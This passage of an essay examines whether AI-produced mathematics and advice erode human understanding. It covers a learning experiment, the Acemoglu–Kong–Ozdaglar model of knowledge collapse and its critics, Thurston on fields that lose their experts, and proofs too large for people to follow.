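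| Had it find and fix their errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 26 people were spread across six groups, so each average comes from only a few people, and they chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The more curious ones may have learned more under any conditions. Still, the figures suggest that machine explanations can help people learn when they ask for them. They also suggest that people in a hurry often don't ask, since Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as possible.

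The experiment lasted about an hour and measured only what people knew immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin cite two other studies with similar findings. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's writing at work but that the improvement disappeared when they next wrote alone. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an exoskeleton because it gave consultants technical abilities that they lost when they no longer had access to it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in ordinary courses in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so AI may not have caused the difference.

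The evidence about machine explanations of research-level results is still mostly anecdotal, such as Huang's use of AI to understand the sum-product proofs. There seems to be no experiment in which specialists study the same machine-made proof with and without an AI's explanation, then try to find a planted error or extend a lemma. Such an experiment would take few resources compared with producing the proofs.

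### A model in which shared knowledge collapses

If people choose how much to learn, better AI could lower the amount. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, work out what might follow for a whole society. In their model, each person makes a decision that depends on general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and on knowledge of their own situation, such as a patient's symptoms. The model rests on these assumptions:

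- Knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge.
- Effort spent on learning produces both kinds. People make the effort to improve their own decisions, and add a little to general knowledge as a by-product.
- The world changes, so old general knowledge gradually becomes less useful.
- AI gives advice about each person's situation, but adds nothing to general knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision with which people know the general facts. It changes from one period to the next according to

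1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ · I · e) + Σ²

Here e is the effort each person makes, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Better AI advice reduces e, because people who have good advice gain less from studying. Each person's decisions may improve at first, but general knowledge, X, then falls. This makes further study less valuable, so e falls again.

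Whether X falls to zero depends on how strongly people's effort responds to a change in the benefit of learning. If the elasticity of effort is 4, a 10 per cent lower benefit reduces effort by about a third. The critical value in the model is exactly 4 because, when X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half their previous effort, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth, and knowledge keeps falling.

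Below an elasticity of 4, knowledge never collapses, though more accurate AI still leaves people with less of it in the long run. Above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. If accuracy is below a threshold, a society can keep its knowledge if it starts with enough, but otherwise loses it all. Once accuracy passes the threshold, general knowledge disappears no matter how much the society started with. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider making AI advice deliberately less precise. Better ways of pooling human knowledge always help.

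The model is purely theoretical, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. A value above 4 would be high, since economists usually find that working hours respond much less to pay, although study may be easier to give up than work. The same critique cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The decline is consistent with part of the model's mechanism, but people who now ask an AI system privately may be learning as much as before. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and so leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

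The assumption that matters most for AI-driven science is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension for fields where machines can check their own output, such as games and formal proof. In that extension, general knowledge never falls to zero, though better AI advice still lowers it. But everyone in the model can use general knowledge without studying it first, so a machine's theorem counts as general knowledge as soon as it is public. The model therefore cannot represent a gap between what machines have verified and what people understand, though it is more useful for explaining why people might stop studying.

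### A literature without experts

Gowers fears a literature that no human community understands, not just one with too few readers. Thurston had already described how this can happen without machines. In his essay, a group of mathematicians can keep ideas alive for years even though its papers record them badly. Newcomers take the papers more literally, and the formalism gradually replaces the thinking behind it. The classification of finite simple groups is now at risk of this as its experts retire.

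Thurston also saw that younger mathematicians counteract it by rediscovering insights for themselves. Meigniez's return to foliations shows that a neglected literature can become useful again, but a few specialists had stayed in that field throughout, and Meigniez had the training to read the old papers. If no one had trained in geometry for forty years, a revival would have had to begin with the textbooks. Whether the outcome Gowers fears happens depends less on the number of unread papers than on whether universities keep training people who could read them.

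AI could also help revive an abandoned field. A student with a patient AI tutor trained on every paper on foliations would find the subject easier to learn than Thurston's readers did. She would still need a reason to start, and the experience of the 1970s suggests that people avoid a subject when they expect someone else to solve its problems first.

### Badly written results and results beyond anyone

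Some results are hard to read only because of how they are written or because readers lack the background. Better writing and teaching can remove this difficulty. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was hard to read partly for these reasons, and mathematicians soon simplified it. The same may be true of the Navier–Stokes proof. An explanation that takes two minutes with one audience can take an hour with another, and a proof that nobody can follow today might be routine for people who grow up with its concepts.

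Other results might be too complex for any human to understand, however well explained. Such results exist in principle. In any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, the length of a theorem's shortest proof has no upper limit that can be computed from the theorem's length. If it did, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit, and work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no computer can do this. So some short theorems have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime. The argument does not establish whether any of these theorems matter to science.

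The best practical candidates for results that humans cannot understand are proofs by exhaustive search. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that this becomes impossible once 7,825 is included. The original proof took up about 200 terabytes. People understand how the computer divided the problem into cases and why the method is sound, but no one can explain why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825. There may be no explanation simpler than the cases themselves, or there may be one that no one has found yet.

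People usually can't tell in advance whether a result can be made easier to understand. A successful simplification shows that it can, but years of failed attempts prove very little. Therefore, none of the machine proofs of 2026 is clearly beyond human understanding. The concept that the grandmasters failed to learn isn't clearly beyond it either, since they had only a short time to study it.

Even if every result were readable, people could still fall further behind. Suppose AI explanations let people learn results ten times faster, while machines double their output each year. The faster learning would offset a little over three years of growth, and then people would fall behind again. To keep up, they would have to keep learning faster, but they have a limited number of hours in a day.

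But the number of results overstates how much there is to understand, because one idea can explain many of them. Someone who understands why number systems of high degree give so many unit distances already knows much of what they need to understand the disproof of the sum-product conjecture. Specialists could grasp most of what is new in the 722 manuscripts of October within a few years if the manuscripts rest on a few dozen new ideas, but they probably never will if each rests on a separate trick. Nobody has yet sorted the manuscripts by the ideas they use, and an AI system could make a first attempt.
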